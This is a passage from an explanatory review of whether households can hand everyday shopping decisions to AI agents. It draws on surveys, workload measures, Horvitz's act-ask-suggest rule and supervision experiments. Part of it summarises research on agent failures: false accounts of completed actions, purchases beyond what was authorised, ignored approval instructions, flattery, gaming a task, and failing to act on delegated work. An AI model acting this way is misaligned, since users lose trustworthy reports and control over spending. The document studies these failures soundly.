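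The share of people who say they would let AI shop for them can vary widely with small changes in the question's wording. In 2025, YouGov found that 14% of Americans trusted AI to place orders for them. In another YouGov survey, of 1,000 Americans, 42% said they were very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases for them. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) cites the marketing agency Croud's finding that 69% would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction. Someone who would let an agent buy batteries once a year could truthfully say yes to Croud's question and no to YouGov's first one.

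Who is surveyed matters as much. *The AI-powered consumer*, by Sena, Wheeler and Prasad, describes a survey by the consultancy PwC of 1,000 New Zealanders who had all used AI for shopping in the past year. PwC reports that 31% of them were comfortable with agents completing purchases, but it had contacted 2,447 people to find these 1,000. If everyone else had said no, the share would have been about 13%, close to EY's 12%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since some of the others might have said yes.

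The surveys agree more on which decisions people would hand over first than on how much they would hand over. Retail Times reports a survey by the payments company Checkout.com in which people were most willing to delegate groceries (45%), followed by household supplies (31%), with financial services last (13%). Accenture's participants, however, put insurance and other recurring services ahead of groceries. The term "financial services" may have made people think of investments and loans, where a mistake costs more than a slightly overpriced phone contract.

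### Do the limits hold in use?

People may not keep to these limits once they have an agent. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) makes the general point that survey preferences may not match what people decide during a live task. People currently delegate less of their shopping than they say they would. About 9% of Accenture's participants were open to autonomous buying, but agents place only a tiny share of orders. The first figure counts people and the second counts orders, and the gap may well shrink.

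Reported use in Europe follows the same order as stated willingness. McKinsey's *An update on European consumer sentiment* (2026) found that roughly half of consumers had used generative AI to learn about products or find ideas. Fewer than a quarter had used it for filling baskets, repeat purchases, checkout or support after buying. People may be choosing not to use AI for these later steps, or their usual shops may not yet offer it.

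Records of behaviour don't rely on people's memories, but they may not show which decisions people handed over. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses browsing histories and finds that people tend to use ChatGPT alongside websites for productive tasks, not during entertainment or social media. This fits the idea that people hand over chores and keep the activities they enjoy. But the researchers could not see the conversations, so someone with a recipe site open may have asked for a week's menu or only for the weight of a cup of flour.

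In the energy trials, people lived with the software, and the limits they set on it depended on the task. They kept the text message about a tariff switch but left car charging almost entirely to the software.

An experiment with language-model agents suggests that people don't always want as much control as possible. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), participants trusted an agent more and worried less about privacy when its autonomy depended on the risk than when it had none. Full autonomy had no significant effect in either direction. Participants were reacting to an agent during a study, and a household's views could change over months of use.

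Good experiences might lead people to delegate more. In Accenture's survey, 31% said that trying an agent on cheap, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomous buying. Bad experiences could have the opposite effect, and they seem common. Chain Store Age's *Survey* article reports research by the media agency Horizon Media in which people said that automated purchases went badly 40% of the time. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites earlier psychological research that found people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperforms a human. A family that starts by letting an agent buy toilet paper may therefore decide whether to hand over the rest of the shopping based on how well those orders go.

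## Does delegation reduce work and mental effort?

An agent saves a household time only if instructing it, checking its work and fixing its mistakes take less time than doing the job. A routine grocery order could easily meet that condition, but no study appears to have timed the same households shopping with and without an agent. The available evidence comes from people who mostly use agents to write software, and from records of how households use a chatbot.

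### Time, workload, cognitive load and worry

Suppose a parent spends 40 minutes every Sunday evening filling an online grocery basket. Those 40 minutes count as time spent. Carrying the crates in from the doorstep adds to the workload, and remembering that one child needs a packed lunch on Wednesday adds to the cognitive load. The parent can also keep worrying when nobody is working on the task, for example by lying awake wondering whether there is any bread for that lunch.

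An agent can save time but add worry, which a study that measured only time would miss. For example, a parent whose agent fills the grocery basket quickly but once left out the bread may save half an hour on Sunday and worry more on Tuesday night.

Time is the easiest of the four to measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) interviewed about 6,100 Americans by telephone, asking each to go through the previous day activity by activity. According to a table from the survey, *Time spent in detailed primary activities*, 15% of people shopped for groceries on an average day in 2025, and those who did spent 47 minutes on it. Averaged over everyone, that is about 7 minutes a day, compared with 34 minutes for preparing food and drink. An agent that eliminated grocery shopping would save about 50 minutes per person per week, plus some travel time, but would leave nearly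 four hours of cooking a week.

The survey has a category for household planning, but it records only the main activity at any moment, so someone who plans dinner while driving home is counted as driving.

In *Beyond Time*, Barigozzi, Biroli and colleagues (2025) gave 415 Italian couples with young children both a time diary and questions about mental load. The questions covered who organises household tasks, how satisfied people are with that arrangement and how often they think about it at work. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how much fatigue they felt over their family's well-being and the daily chores. The best predictor of fatigue was dissatisfaction with how the couple divided the organising. An agent could therefore save a couple time without making either partner less tired. The survey answers reflect how people see their situation and can't be converted into minutes.

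Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire from the 1980s that NASA calls the gold standard for measuring subjective workload. People rate a task on six scales, normally just after finishing it. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) explains that in the original version, people also compare the scales in 15 pairs, choosing the one in each pair that matters more to their own idea of workload. The number of times a person picks a scale becomes its weight. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) notes that researchers now commonly skip the comparisons and use the unweighted ratings.

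An overall score can hide a change in the kind of work. Here are some invented ratings, from 0 to 100, for a shopper who moves from choosing groceries to supervising an agent:

| Scale | Choosing by hand | Supervising an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 50 | 60 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 20 |
| Effort | 50 | 40 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 20 | 35 |
| Frustration | 30 | 50 |
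| Plain average | 35 | 35 |

The unweighted average is the same for choosing and supervising. But if this shopper gives mental demand a weight of 5, frustration 4, effort 3, time pressure 2, performance 1 and physical demand 0, the weighted scores are 41 for choosing and 46 for supervising, so by that measure the agent has made the job harder. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the six scales separately, as many already do.

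The index has deeper problems. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, point out that researchers on human-computer interaction often use "mental workload" and "cognitive load" interchangeably, and that there is no agreed definition of mental workload. They also tested the index against a newer questionnaire and found little evidence that the two scores rose and fell together or that both responded when a task got harder, as good measures of the same thing should. Hart adds that no particular score marks the point at which workload becomes too high. In a household, thinking about food never finishes, so there is also no obvious time to hand out the questionnaire.

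Interviews are better at capturing worry and the thinking between tasks, but they depend on memory. *Babysitting AI Agents* suggests how much people forget. Only 36 of 73 experienced users described a specific failure of the kind the study covered when asked to recall an agent letting them down. Their stories included 14 of the study's 23 types of failure, but once participants had read examples, each of the 23 was familiar to at least some of them from experience.

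### What an agent saves

A simple sum gives the time an agent saves on one task:

net saving = old time − instructing − checking − (chance of a repair × time a repair takes)

The figures below are illustrative, in minutes:

| Case | Old time | Instructing | Checking | Expected repair | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check, few mistakes | 40 | 5 | 8 | 20% × 30 = 6 | 21 |
| Long check, many mistakes | 40 | 5 | 20 | 50% × 30 = 15 | 0 |
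| Quick check, but the family already reorders a saved basket | 15 | 5 | 8 | 20% × 30 = 6 | −4 |

The households most likely to try an agent may already shop online and have a saved list. An agent would save these households much less effort than it would save a family that spends 40 minutes choosing what to buy.

The 21 minutes saved in the first case are an average. The household saves 27 minutes in four weeks out of five. In the fifth, which people may well remember best, it loses 3 minutes because it does the repair on top of everything else.

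More checking isn't always worth the time. Going from 8 minutes of checking to 20 adds 12 minutes, but repairs after the 8-minute check take only 6 minutes on average. Even if the longer check prevented every repair, the household would lose 6 minutes on average. The longer check might still be right where a mistake could do more harm than wasting time, as with a nut allergy.

The sum also leaves out setup time. If a family spends two hours telling an agent about its tastes, allergies and budget, and then saves 21 minutes on each weekly shop, it needs about six weeks to recover those hours. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* uses similar reasoning in its model, in which a household adopts the technology if it expects to save more time than it needs to learn it.

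The sum also doesn't reflect when the minutes fall. A parent might hardly mind spending five minutes on instructions on the train, but may find one question about yoghurt in the middle of a meeting more trouble than it is worth.

### "Babysitting" an agent

*Babysitting AI Agents* opens with a Reddit user who supervises most of what an agent does. In the researchers' paraphrase, the agent strays so often that "the process ends up taking several times longer than just doing it myself". By the sum above, that user's net saving is well below zero.

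The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for delegation failures, meaning cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. A case could count even if the task eventually succeeded. They excluded general complaints, service outages and tasks that were too hard for the software.

The researchers drew up a first list of failure types from 120 posts, then had a language model search larger samples for types they had missed. The final list had 23 types in seven groups. A language model then labelled the whole collection. In a check against human labels on 95 posts, about 95% of the failures it reported were correct, but it missed around a third of the failures in those posts. In the full collection, it found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

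| Group | Share of failures | What the agent does | An invented grocery example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Runs on without progress, wastes time or money, or stops too soon | Compares tinned tomatoes for an hour |
| Following instructions | 26.8% | Ignores an instruction, plans badly or departs from the plan | Buys mushrooms for a family that banned them |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Gives a false account of its actions, tools or sources | Confirms a delivery it never booked |
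| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Does more than the user asked, or asks permission too rarely or too often | Signs up for a delivery subscription |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Flatters, gives way or sounds too sure | Agrees that one chicken will feed twelve |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Reveals private data | Tells a shop when the house will be empty |
| Gaming the task | 1.9% | Meets the request but misses its purpose | Stays within budget by leaving out Friday's dinner |

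The most common single complaint was that the agent kept running without making progress (15.4%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%). These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. People post about what annoys or surprises them, and nobody knows how many tasks were uneventful.

To estimate how common the failures were, the researchers surveyed the 73 users in July and August 2026. Each participant read about five types of failure and said whether they had experienced each one. Of the 365 answers, 187 were yes. Fifteen of the 17 people asked about it had seen an agent give in to them when the person was wrong, and 11 of 17 had seen one keep running without making progress. Only one of 14 had seen an agent expose private information. These groups are small, and the survey recorded whether people had ever experienced a failure, not how often.

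Participants expected the most serious failures, such as bypassing a security control, to be the hardest to notice. The same might be true of grocery shopping, where a shopper would see the wrong yoghurt in the basket but may only discover an unwanted subscription on a bank statement.

People responded to these failures by supervising their agents in several ways. More careful instructions were the most common long-term remedy, accounting for 36% of those participants described. People tended to restrict what an agent could do after it overstepped its authority, and to check by hand after it gave a false account of its work. One participant discarded all the agent's changes, redid the job, and from then on inspected each change instead of trusting the agent's summary. Another set time limits and required approval before the agent could expand a task.

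Both people rated the failure near the bottom of the seriousness scale and said they would probably delegate again. Users' ratings of seriousness may therefore reveal little about how much work a failure caused. The study doesn't establish the amount of work either, because it recorded what people did about failures but not how long they spent on it.

People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious than those who had only read about it, and were more willing to delegate afterwards. They may have learned to cope. But the researchers recruited only experienced users, so they may also have missed people who coped badly and stopped using agents.

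Almost half of the participants were software engineers, and the Reddit communities were largely about coding. About half of the participants had used agents for planning and organisation, but the study doesn't separate use at home from use at work. Although it is good evidence of the kinds of supervision agents can require, it is weak evidence of how much supervision a grocery order needs.

### Supervision at work

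*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, divides the work of supervising an agent into four activities: setting limits before handing over a task, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing and correcting the result. When delegating grocery shopping, a household might ban certain ingredients, agree on a menu, glance at the basket as it fills, and check the order before paying.

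*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes how developers have also reduced this work by giving much of the reviewing to other agents and turning checks they kept repeating into reusable ones. A household could similarly use a rule that flags any product not on the shopping list, which would have caught Matt Smith's 72 eggs.

Some developers still reviewed the work themselves after the agents finished, because "agents and humans catch different types of errors". Others kept some of the supervision so they would still understand their own projects. Similarly, someone who never looks at the grocery basket may lose track of what food costs.

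Results from office work may not apply to household decisions. Developers are paid for the time they spend supervising, and they can often check within seconds whether a program works by running a test. A parent can't run a similar test to find out whether a six-year-old will eat lentils. However, most mistakes in a grocery order are easier to understand than a fault in a large program, and the effects of a bad dinner are brief.

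### Time saved at home

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* attempts to measure how AI affects time use at home, using browsing data from American home computers from 2021 to 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release. Its main result is that ChatGPT made households 76% to 176% more efficient at "productive" online tasks, a category that includes education, job hunting and shopping. The researchers inferred this gain in several steps and did not time anyone doing a task.

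Someone who has just lost a job may start using ChatGPT and browse differently for that reason alone, so comparing users with non-users would not isolate ChatGPT's effect. The researchers therefore calculated how much of each household's browsing in 2021 was on sites whose functions ChatGPT could largely take over. Households with more of this browsing were later more likely to try ChatGPT. Using this difference, the researchers estimated that adopting ChatGPT increased time on leisure sites about 4.5-fold and barely changed time on productive sites.

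The researchers then used a model to estimate efficiency gains from those changes. Rainy weather keeps people indoors and online, so they used it to measure how households normally divide extra browsing time. On a logarithmic scale, productive browsing normally grows about 0.68 times as much as leisure browsing. Leisure browsing had grown by 1.51, so productive browsing should have grown by about 1.02, but it grew by only 0.01. In the model, the missing 1.01 comes from people finishing their tasks faster, an efficiency gain of about 175%. The lower figures in the range come from different assumptions, such as that ChatGPT also made leisure browsing somewhat more efficient.

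The 4.5-fold increase is somewhat doubtful. Households a typical step higher on the 2021 measure were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT, and they did about 4% more leisure browsing. The method attributes that whole 4% to the few extra households that adopted ChatGPT. If anything else increased leisure browsing in the same households, the calculation would magnify that effect about fortyfold. The estimate is more credible because the households showed no such difference in the year before ChatGPT came out.

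The source of the extra leisure time is also unclear. Time on productive sites did not fall and total browsing rose, so the extra leisure did not replace chores at the computer. People may have watched less television or used their phones less, but the data doesn't cover either.

The study offers even less support for time savings in shopping. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, gives buying laundry detergent as an example of a productive task in its summary of the results, but adopting ChatGPT had no significant effect on the share of browsing that households spent on shopping sites. ChatGPT users were also less likely than similar non-users to be on such sites in the half hour around a ChatGPT session. The data ends in 2024, when ChatGPT mainly answered questions and most of today's shopping agents didn't exist. The study therefore provides some evidence about getting information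 faster, but very little about delegating the weekly shop.

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), forty participants completed 80 shopping sessions with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Sessions took about six minutes on average, and participants rated their satisfaction with what they chose at 4.5 out of 5. Some comments suggested that Rufus reduced effort, while others concerned poor personalisation and a lack of control. The researchers compared these shoppers with simulated ones, not with people shopping unaided, so the study doesn't show whether Rufus saved time. The sessions also ended with the purchase, before anyone could discover a mistake.

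Home studies of other kinds of delegation don't show whether handing everyday decisions to an autonomous agent reduces work and mental effort. Vegetable box customers still had to shop for everything else, and people who corrected Tariff Agent's forecasts were supervising a task that many households otherwise ignore. Parents who used meal kits described some relief from planning, but a company's cooks had designed those meals, and nobody had to check whether software had understood a request.

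We lack evidence from homes on how long households spend supervising a shopping agent, how they rate the workload, and whether they think or worry less about food after several months of using one.

### From choosing to supervising

Even if an agent saves time, the remaining work shifts from choosing to checking. People who choose their own groceries get ideas along the way, notice what is in season and may enjoy it, while those who supervise an agent check a finished basket for possible mistakes, most of which the agent hasn't made.

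Checking an agent's decisions can be tiring. Hart cites research showing that watching for rare events can involve an extremely high workload because it is boring, even when the task looks undemanding. Reviewing a shopping basket for a few minutes is much less taxing than monitoring a control panel, but the finding is a reason not to assume that someone who only checks has an easier time.

New appliances made many chores far less exhausting, but the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983), a history of American housework, that they did not greatly reduce the hours housewives worked. One reason was that standards rose. Once a machine made laundry easier, families expected clean clothes more often. Some work also moved back into the home. Shops had once delivered many goods, but as families acquired cars, housewives began driving to the shops to collect them.

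Home delivery has since undone some of that last change, so technology doesn't always move work in the same direction. Rising standards are a more likely problem with agents. Suppose a family rotates the same five dinners, and an agent makes it effortless to plan something new. The family saves 21 minutes on shopping but cooks two unfamiliar dishes that each take 15 minutes longer than the old ones, so it spends 9 more minutes overall.

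The family may be happy with that because it is eating better. A household can benefit from technology without gaining free time, which is what Cowan's argument is about. But the person who cooks may be less pleased than the person who asked for more variety.

The browsing study is consistent with Cowan's argument, although its researchers emphasise the growth in leisure. If ChatGPT really made productive tasks about twice as efficient, and people kept spending the same time on them, they must have done about twice as much. The extra work might have gone into better job applications, or into planning holidays in more detail than necessary.

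### Less checking as agents improve

Supervision could become less work if agents make fewer mistakes, particularly for routine purchases. As calculated earlier, an agent that gets each item right 98% of the time will fill a forty-item basket without a mistake only 45% of the time. An agent that gets each item right 99.9% of the time will do so 96% of the time.

A household that trusted such an agent might spend only 2 minutes instructing it and 2 checking its work. With a 4% chance of a 30-minute repair, the household would save about 35 of the original 40 minutes. Of the 14 additional minutes saved, about 9 would come from shorter instructions and checks and only about 5 from fewer repairs. If the household kept instructing and checking as before, it would save only 26 minutes with the better agent.

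Routine purchases suit this kind of trust because the household knows what it wants and can learn from experience how often the agent makes mistakes. Few people inspect a standing order for coffee every month, and most drivers on the British smart-charging tariff rarely interfered with the software. A person could stop checking orders for rice and washing powder much sooner than purchases for a child with an allergy.

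But as mistakes become rarer, people may become worse at spotting them, so a cursory check may no longer be worth even two minutes. Automatic checks, such as comparing the shopping basket with the list, aren't affected by boredom and could replace some of the human ones.

People may also use a more reliable agent for harder jobs. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, failures to follow instructions fell from 31% of reported failures to 21% over 18 months, while the share involving wasted time and resources grew. The researchers suggest that agents may have become better at following instructions and that users responded by giving them larger, more complex tasks. A household that no longer checks the rice might next ask its agent to plan Christmas dinner for twelve. The household would still save time on the rice, but it might not do less supervising overall.

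## When should an agent act, ask or only suggest?

A shopping agent that predicts a family will probably run out of milk soon can order more, ask whether the family wants some, or do nothing. Ordering saves the most work if the prediction is right, but leaves the family with extra milk to use up if it is wrong. Asking prevents most of these mistakes but interrupts someone. In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out a way to choose between the three options.

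### Horvitz's rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to check their calendar or make an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it opened the calendar and filled in the details, asked whether the user wanted help, or waited.

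The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, then for each option:

expected utility = *p* × (utility if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (utility if unwanted)

Here are some illustrative utilities for the milk:

| Option | The family wants milk | The family doesn't want milk |
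|---|---|---|
| Order it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If the family wants milk and the agent does nothing, that still scores 0.4, because somebody can buy a carton at the corner shop. Asking always scores below 1, because answering takes some attention.

The expected utilities are *p* for ordering, 0.8 + 0.1*p* for asking and 1 − 0.6*p* for doing nothing. The agent should therefore do nothing when *p* is below about 0.29, order when it is above about 0.89, and ask in between. At *p* = 0.7, for example, the expected utility is 0.87 for asking, 0.70 for ordering and 0.58 for doing nothing.

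If the agent couldn't ask, it would order whenever *p* was above 62.5%, where *p* equals 1 − 0.6*p*. Letting it ask therefore prevents some mistaken orders and some empty fridges.

Asking corresponds to the suggestion-only setting in the Tariff Agent trials. Horvitz also recommended that an agent do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing. A grocery agent could similarly put milk in the basket and leave the checkout to the family. This interrupts nobody, but it only helps if someone looks at the basket before the milk runs out.

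### What moves the thresholds

The thresholds depend on the gaps between the utilities, so they move when a mistake becomes more costly or a question more annoying:

| Situation | Changed utilities | Ask above | Order above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | None | 29% | 89% |
| An unwanted order does more harm | Order, unwanted: −1 | 29% | 95% |
| The family can easily cancel | Order, unwanted: 0.6 | 29% | 67% |
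| Running out would be worse | Do nothing, wanted: 0.1 | 20% | 89% |
| The user is busy | Ask: 0.7 wanted, 0.6 unwanted | 57% | 67% |
| The user is very busy | Ask: 0.6 wanted, 0.5 unwanted | Never | 62.5% |

If running out of milk would be worse than usual, perhaps because guests are coming for breakfast, the agent should ask sooner. Its threshold for ordering without asking should stay the same, because that threshold compares only ordering with asking, and neither leaves the family without milk.

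Horvitz argued that LookOut should be more certain before acting if the user was concentrating on something else, because acting on a wrong guess put a window over whatever the user was doing. A grocery agent, by contrast, can order milk without interrupting the user but has to interrupt them to ask a question, so the table supports ordering on weaker evidence when they are busy.

The agent can often avoid this problem by waiting. LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer emails, because people needed more time to read them. A question about milk can usually wait until the user has finished work, when it will be less disruptive.

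The rule also depends on accurate utilities and probabilities. LookOut let users set the utilities, or simply the two thresholds, but few families would want to do that for every product. They could more easily say "order the basics if you're fairly sure" and let the agent adjust as they accept or cancel its orders. The agent's probability estimates may be wrong too. If it estimates a 90% chance of being right in cases where it is right only 70% of the time, it will order when it should have asked.

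Even an accurate *p* measures only how likely the family is to want milk, not how likely the agent is to buy the right carton. The agent that put 72 eggs in Matt Smith's basket might have been quite sure that he wanted them. Households therefore also need limits that apply no matter how confident the agent is.

### Which control catches which mistake

| Control | What it can catch | What gets through |
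|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Huge quantities and very expensive products | Wrong items at ordinary prices |
| List of allowed shops | Unfamiliar or fraudulent sellers | Wrong items from a familiar shop |
| Banned ingredients | Products that list a known allergen or a hated food | Errors in the product data, and anything nobody thought to ban |
| Approval before payment | Whatever a person notices in the basket | Forgotten items, and extras in a long order |
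| Notice afterwards | Unwanted purchases, including repeated ones | The first mistake, unless the family can still cancel |
| Cancellation window | Mistakes that someone notices in time | Mistakes that show up only on delivery |

A spending cap still leaves room for waste. If a family normally spends $120 a week and sets a cap of $150, the agent can waste $30 without exceeding it. The cap might well have allowed Smith's eggs, since four cartons don't cost much, but a limit on quantity would have stopped the order.

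Notice and cancellation work much better together. If the agent sends a message at nine in the evening about an order that the shop will pack at midnight, the family has three hours to change it. If they couldn't cancel, they would only learn what to expect. In the milk example, easy cancellation lowers the threshold for ordering from 89% to 67%, so it could spare the family a lot of questions. But somebody has to read the message in time, and a family too busy to answer questions may also be too busy to read it.

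Caps, bans and lists of shops take effort to set up but little afterwards, whereas approval takes effort with every order. It makes sense to set fixed limits for anything the family can state in advance and save approvals for choices that depend on what is happening that week, such as what to cook for visitors.

### Reviewer, Planner and Operator

Setting every permission separately would be tedious, so a household might prefer to start from a ready-made profile. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, use three such profiles to test agents that start work without a request. One of their simulated users, Jordan, asks whether a computer monitor really costs £150. A good agent works out that Jordan will also need a £10 cable, which brings the total to £160. What it may do next depends on Jordan's profile:

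| Action | Reviewer | Planner | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read records and keep private notes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Save a purchase plan | Ask first | Allowed | Allowed |
| Place the £160 order | Ask first | Ask first | Allowed |
| Claim a replacement or a price refund | Ask first | Ask first | Ask first |

Even the Operator profile allows only this particular purchase. If the wrong cable arrives, or the monitor's price drops and Jordan can claim £15 back, the agent must ask before contacting the shop. This applies even when Jordan would receive money, because a claim is a statement to the shop in Jordan's name, and the agent could have misread the delivery photos.

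A family could use different profiles for different purchases, such as Operator for milk and Reviewer for baby food. Oh and colleagues also expect preferences to vary by task and change with experience.

Agents often failed to follow the profiles. The researchers tested 23 combinations of a language model and the software that connects it to its tools, running each one 90 times through simulated situations lasting several days. The best combination, which used Claude Opus 5, went exactly as far as the user wanted in only 54% of tasks.

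Many of the errors came from doing too little. In tasks that the user had fully delegated, the agents on average made no valid attempt to act 77% of the time, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 5. Caution may not explain all of this, since an agent also had to notice that something needed doing, and the average includes some very small models. The main tests also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Turning it on for GPT 5.6 Sol raised its match with users' wishes only from 51% to 54%, but newer models may do better.

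In a separate study, 30 people who were familiar with language models read accounts of an agent's work over a simulated week and rated how much they would trust it. The agent's results were always correct, but it sometimes ignored the user's instructions about approval. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent began ignoring these instructions, and rose by only 1.27 points when it went back to following them. Unnecessary questions also damaged trust. One participant wrote, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice".

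However, people minded unauthorised actions more than unnecessary questions. Participants also chose between an agent that followed the user's instructions about approval but left out a detail and one that ignored them but did complete work. When the user had required approval, 68% of choices went to the agent that asked, despite the missing detail. When the user had told the agent to go ahead, only 15% went to the agent that did so. This supports asking when the agent is unsure whether it has permission. But participants only read about the questions, so they may have underestimated how annoying it would be to answer them while doing something else, such as cooking dinner.

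### What people do with the power to refuse

In an experiment for the 2018 thesis, Verame gave 20 people, mostly students, 20 minutes to buy eight items on a shopping website. They could pay the full retail price or send an agent to find another buyer willing to share a wholesale pack. They could also earn 25p at a time by guessing the tags on photographs, so time spent shopping cost them money. The participants didn't know that the other buyers were simulated, and the agents were far simpler than today's.

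Participants bought about 95% of the items through agents but nearly always kept the final decision. They set 311 of their 324 agents (96%) to ask before buying, the other 13 to buy and then notify them, and none to buy silently. Someone who refused several offers might create many agents and so skew the 96%, but 18 of the 20 participants always chose to confirm. The other two reasoned that checking would waste time because any deal the agent found would be cheaper than the retail price. They were right about the price, because these agents could not make an offer above it.

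People did use their power to refuse. Ten participants had an agent that looked for an equal split of the cost, and on average they rejected 14% of its offers. The other ten had an agent that always offered 10% less than the retail price, which was often more than the other buyer was paying, and they rejected 51%. These offers were still discounts, but many participants disliked paying more than someone else for the same rice.

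Refusing did little good, however, because the agent didn't learn from it and tended to repeat the same offer. One participant was so disheartened that she stopped looking at the prices and accepted everything. An approval step works better if the user can explain what is wrong, for example by replying "only if we split it equally", and the agent can act on the answer.

Whether people refuse an offer also depends on what they can see. Participants had to click a button to see the other buyer's price, and those who did rejected 43% of offers on average, compared with 6% for those who did not. Everyone with the less fair agent looked, so worse offers may explain much of this gap. Still, people can't object to an unfair split they haven't seen, and a grocery agent that shows only the total hides most of what they might want to change.

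A more recent experiment, *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (Balaskas, Komis and colleagues, 2026), more directly compared asking with acting. It tracked the eye movements of 72 people as they did three shopping tasks through a chat assistant. Sometimes the assistant only made recommendations. At other times it added products to the basket, applied coupons or chose the delivery option, and the user could undo or edit these actions. Some participants saw only brief messages, while others also saw a preview of each action and the reason for it.

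When the assistant acted, people finished sooner but felt more uneasy and less in control, trusted it less and were more likely to override it. Part of the increase in overrides may be unavoidable, because people can ignore a bad recommendation but have to undo a bad purchase. With previews and explanations, people lost less trust and control and started checking the assistant's actions sooner, but overrides did not reliably fall. This may be good, because explanations that discouraged people from correcting an agent would be dangerous when it was wrong.

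Participants in both experiments preferred to keep control, which fits the surveys, where few people said they would let an agent buy for them without approval. But the laboratory participants had only just started using the agent, and someone who has approved the same milk order every week for a year may feel differently.

### Approving without reading

Approval catches mistakes only if people check what they are approving. An agent could make checking easier by showing how confident it is. Verame tested this with 60 people, who could correct grammar in English paragraphs or work on handwritten documents that an agent had supposedly typed up. They could check each document, accept it unread or leave it. Half the participants also saw one of five confidence labels, from "very low" to "very high". A researcher had typed the documents in advance and planted the mistakes, so the experiment shows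 how people respond to confidence labels, not how well current agents judge their own work.

People who saw the labels used the agent more, completing 354 of its documents compared with 262 in the other group. They also accepted more documents unread, mostly those with high ratings. Across both groups, participants accepted 126 documents unread, and 27 of those contained a mistake.

The labels didn't make the submitted work significantly more accurate or faster. They were also slightly misleading, because one of the six "very high" documents contained a mistake while none of the six "high" ones did. People still accepted the "very high" documents most often. A grocery agent that said "I'm sure about 38 items, please check these two" would save a lot of reading, but it would discourage people from checking the 38 for mistakes, such as unwanted eggs.

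Checking accurate work can also be dull. One participant moved on to the low-confidence documents because the accurate ones "kinda got boring" and she wanted something to correct. Of the 60 participants, 32 complained that the sound announcing each finished document distracted or stressed them.

Giving people more control doesn't necessarily lead to better results. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people use an agent for six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers randomly varied whether people could edit the plan, and whether they could approve or correct each step. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that is now long out of date, so its success rates are history:

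| What the user could do | All six tasks | Currency | Alarms | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Correct the steps | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Edit the plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

Over all six tasks, the differences were not statistically significant. Control helped when people could find and fix a mistake. For instance, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and people who supervised the steps sometimes caught the error. But the original plan for the alarms was perfect, and people who could edit it often made it worse. Taking part in both planning and execution was also more mentally taxing.

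People's poor judgement of the plans was the more worrying result, and it may stay relevant longer than the success rates. Three tasks began with a flawed plan, and most participants trusted it anyway. No more than 27% of people in any group judged one of these plans correctly, and being able to edit the plan didn't reliably help. Some flawed plans still led to the right result, so trusting them did not always do harm. But a plan, like a basket of groceries, can easily look sensible and be wrong.

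Asking is less useful when the user approves requests carelessly. In the milk example, if the user says yes to half of the questions without reading them, asking about unwanted milk is worth 0.4 instead of 0.8, because half of those questions lead to an order the family doesn't want. Asking is then the best option only when the probability that the family wants milk is about 55–80%, compared with 29–89% before. If the user always says yes, asking is worse than ordering at every probability, because it leads to the same purchases and adds an interruption.

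Asking too many questions can make each one less useful, while asking too few lets mistakes through. Suppose a grocery basket contains 40 items and each question takes 20 seconds to answer. Asking about everything takes over 13 minutes, a large part of the time an agent might save. Asking only about the six items the agent is unsure of takes two minutes. If it is right about the other 34 items 97% of the time, roughly one of them will still be wrong. Most families would probably accept one wrong yoghurt to save 11 minutes, but not if the item could contain nuts. Products like that need a fixed ban or a question every time.

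Better timing can also make questions less of a burden. In Oh and colleagues' study, participants accepted correct help only 27% of the time when it competed with their current work, but accepted help that the agent prepared overnight 98% of the time, even though it needed correcting in the morning. In another comparison, the immediate help needed only ten minutes of review and put no deadline at risk, but participants still chose the overnight version 64% of the time. A shopping agent could likewise save its questions during the day and ask them together in the evening.

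Most of these experiments took each participant less than an hour, so they can't show how carefully people read their fiftieth approval request. A household would need to know that before relying on approval requests.

### Pausing only for sensitive data

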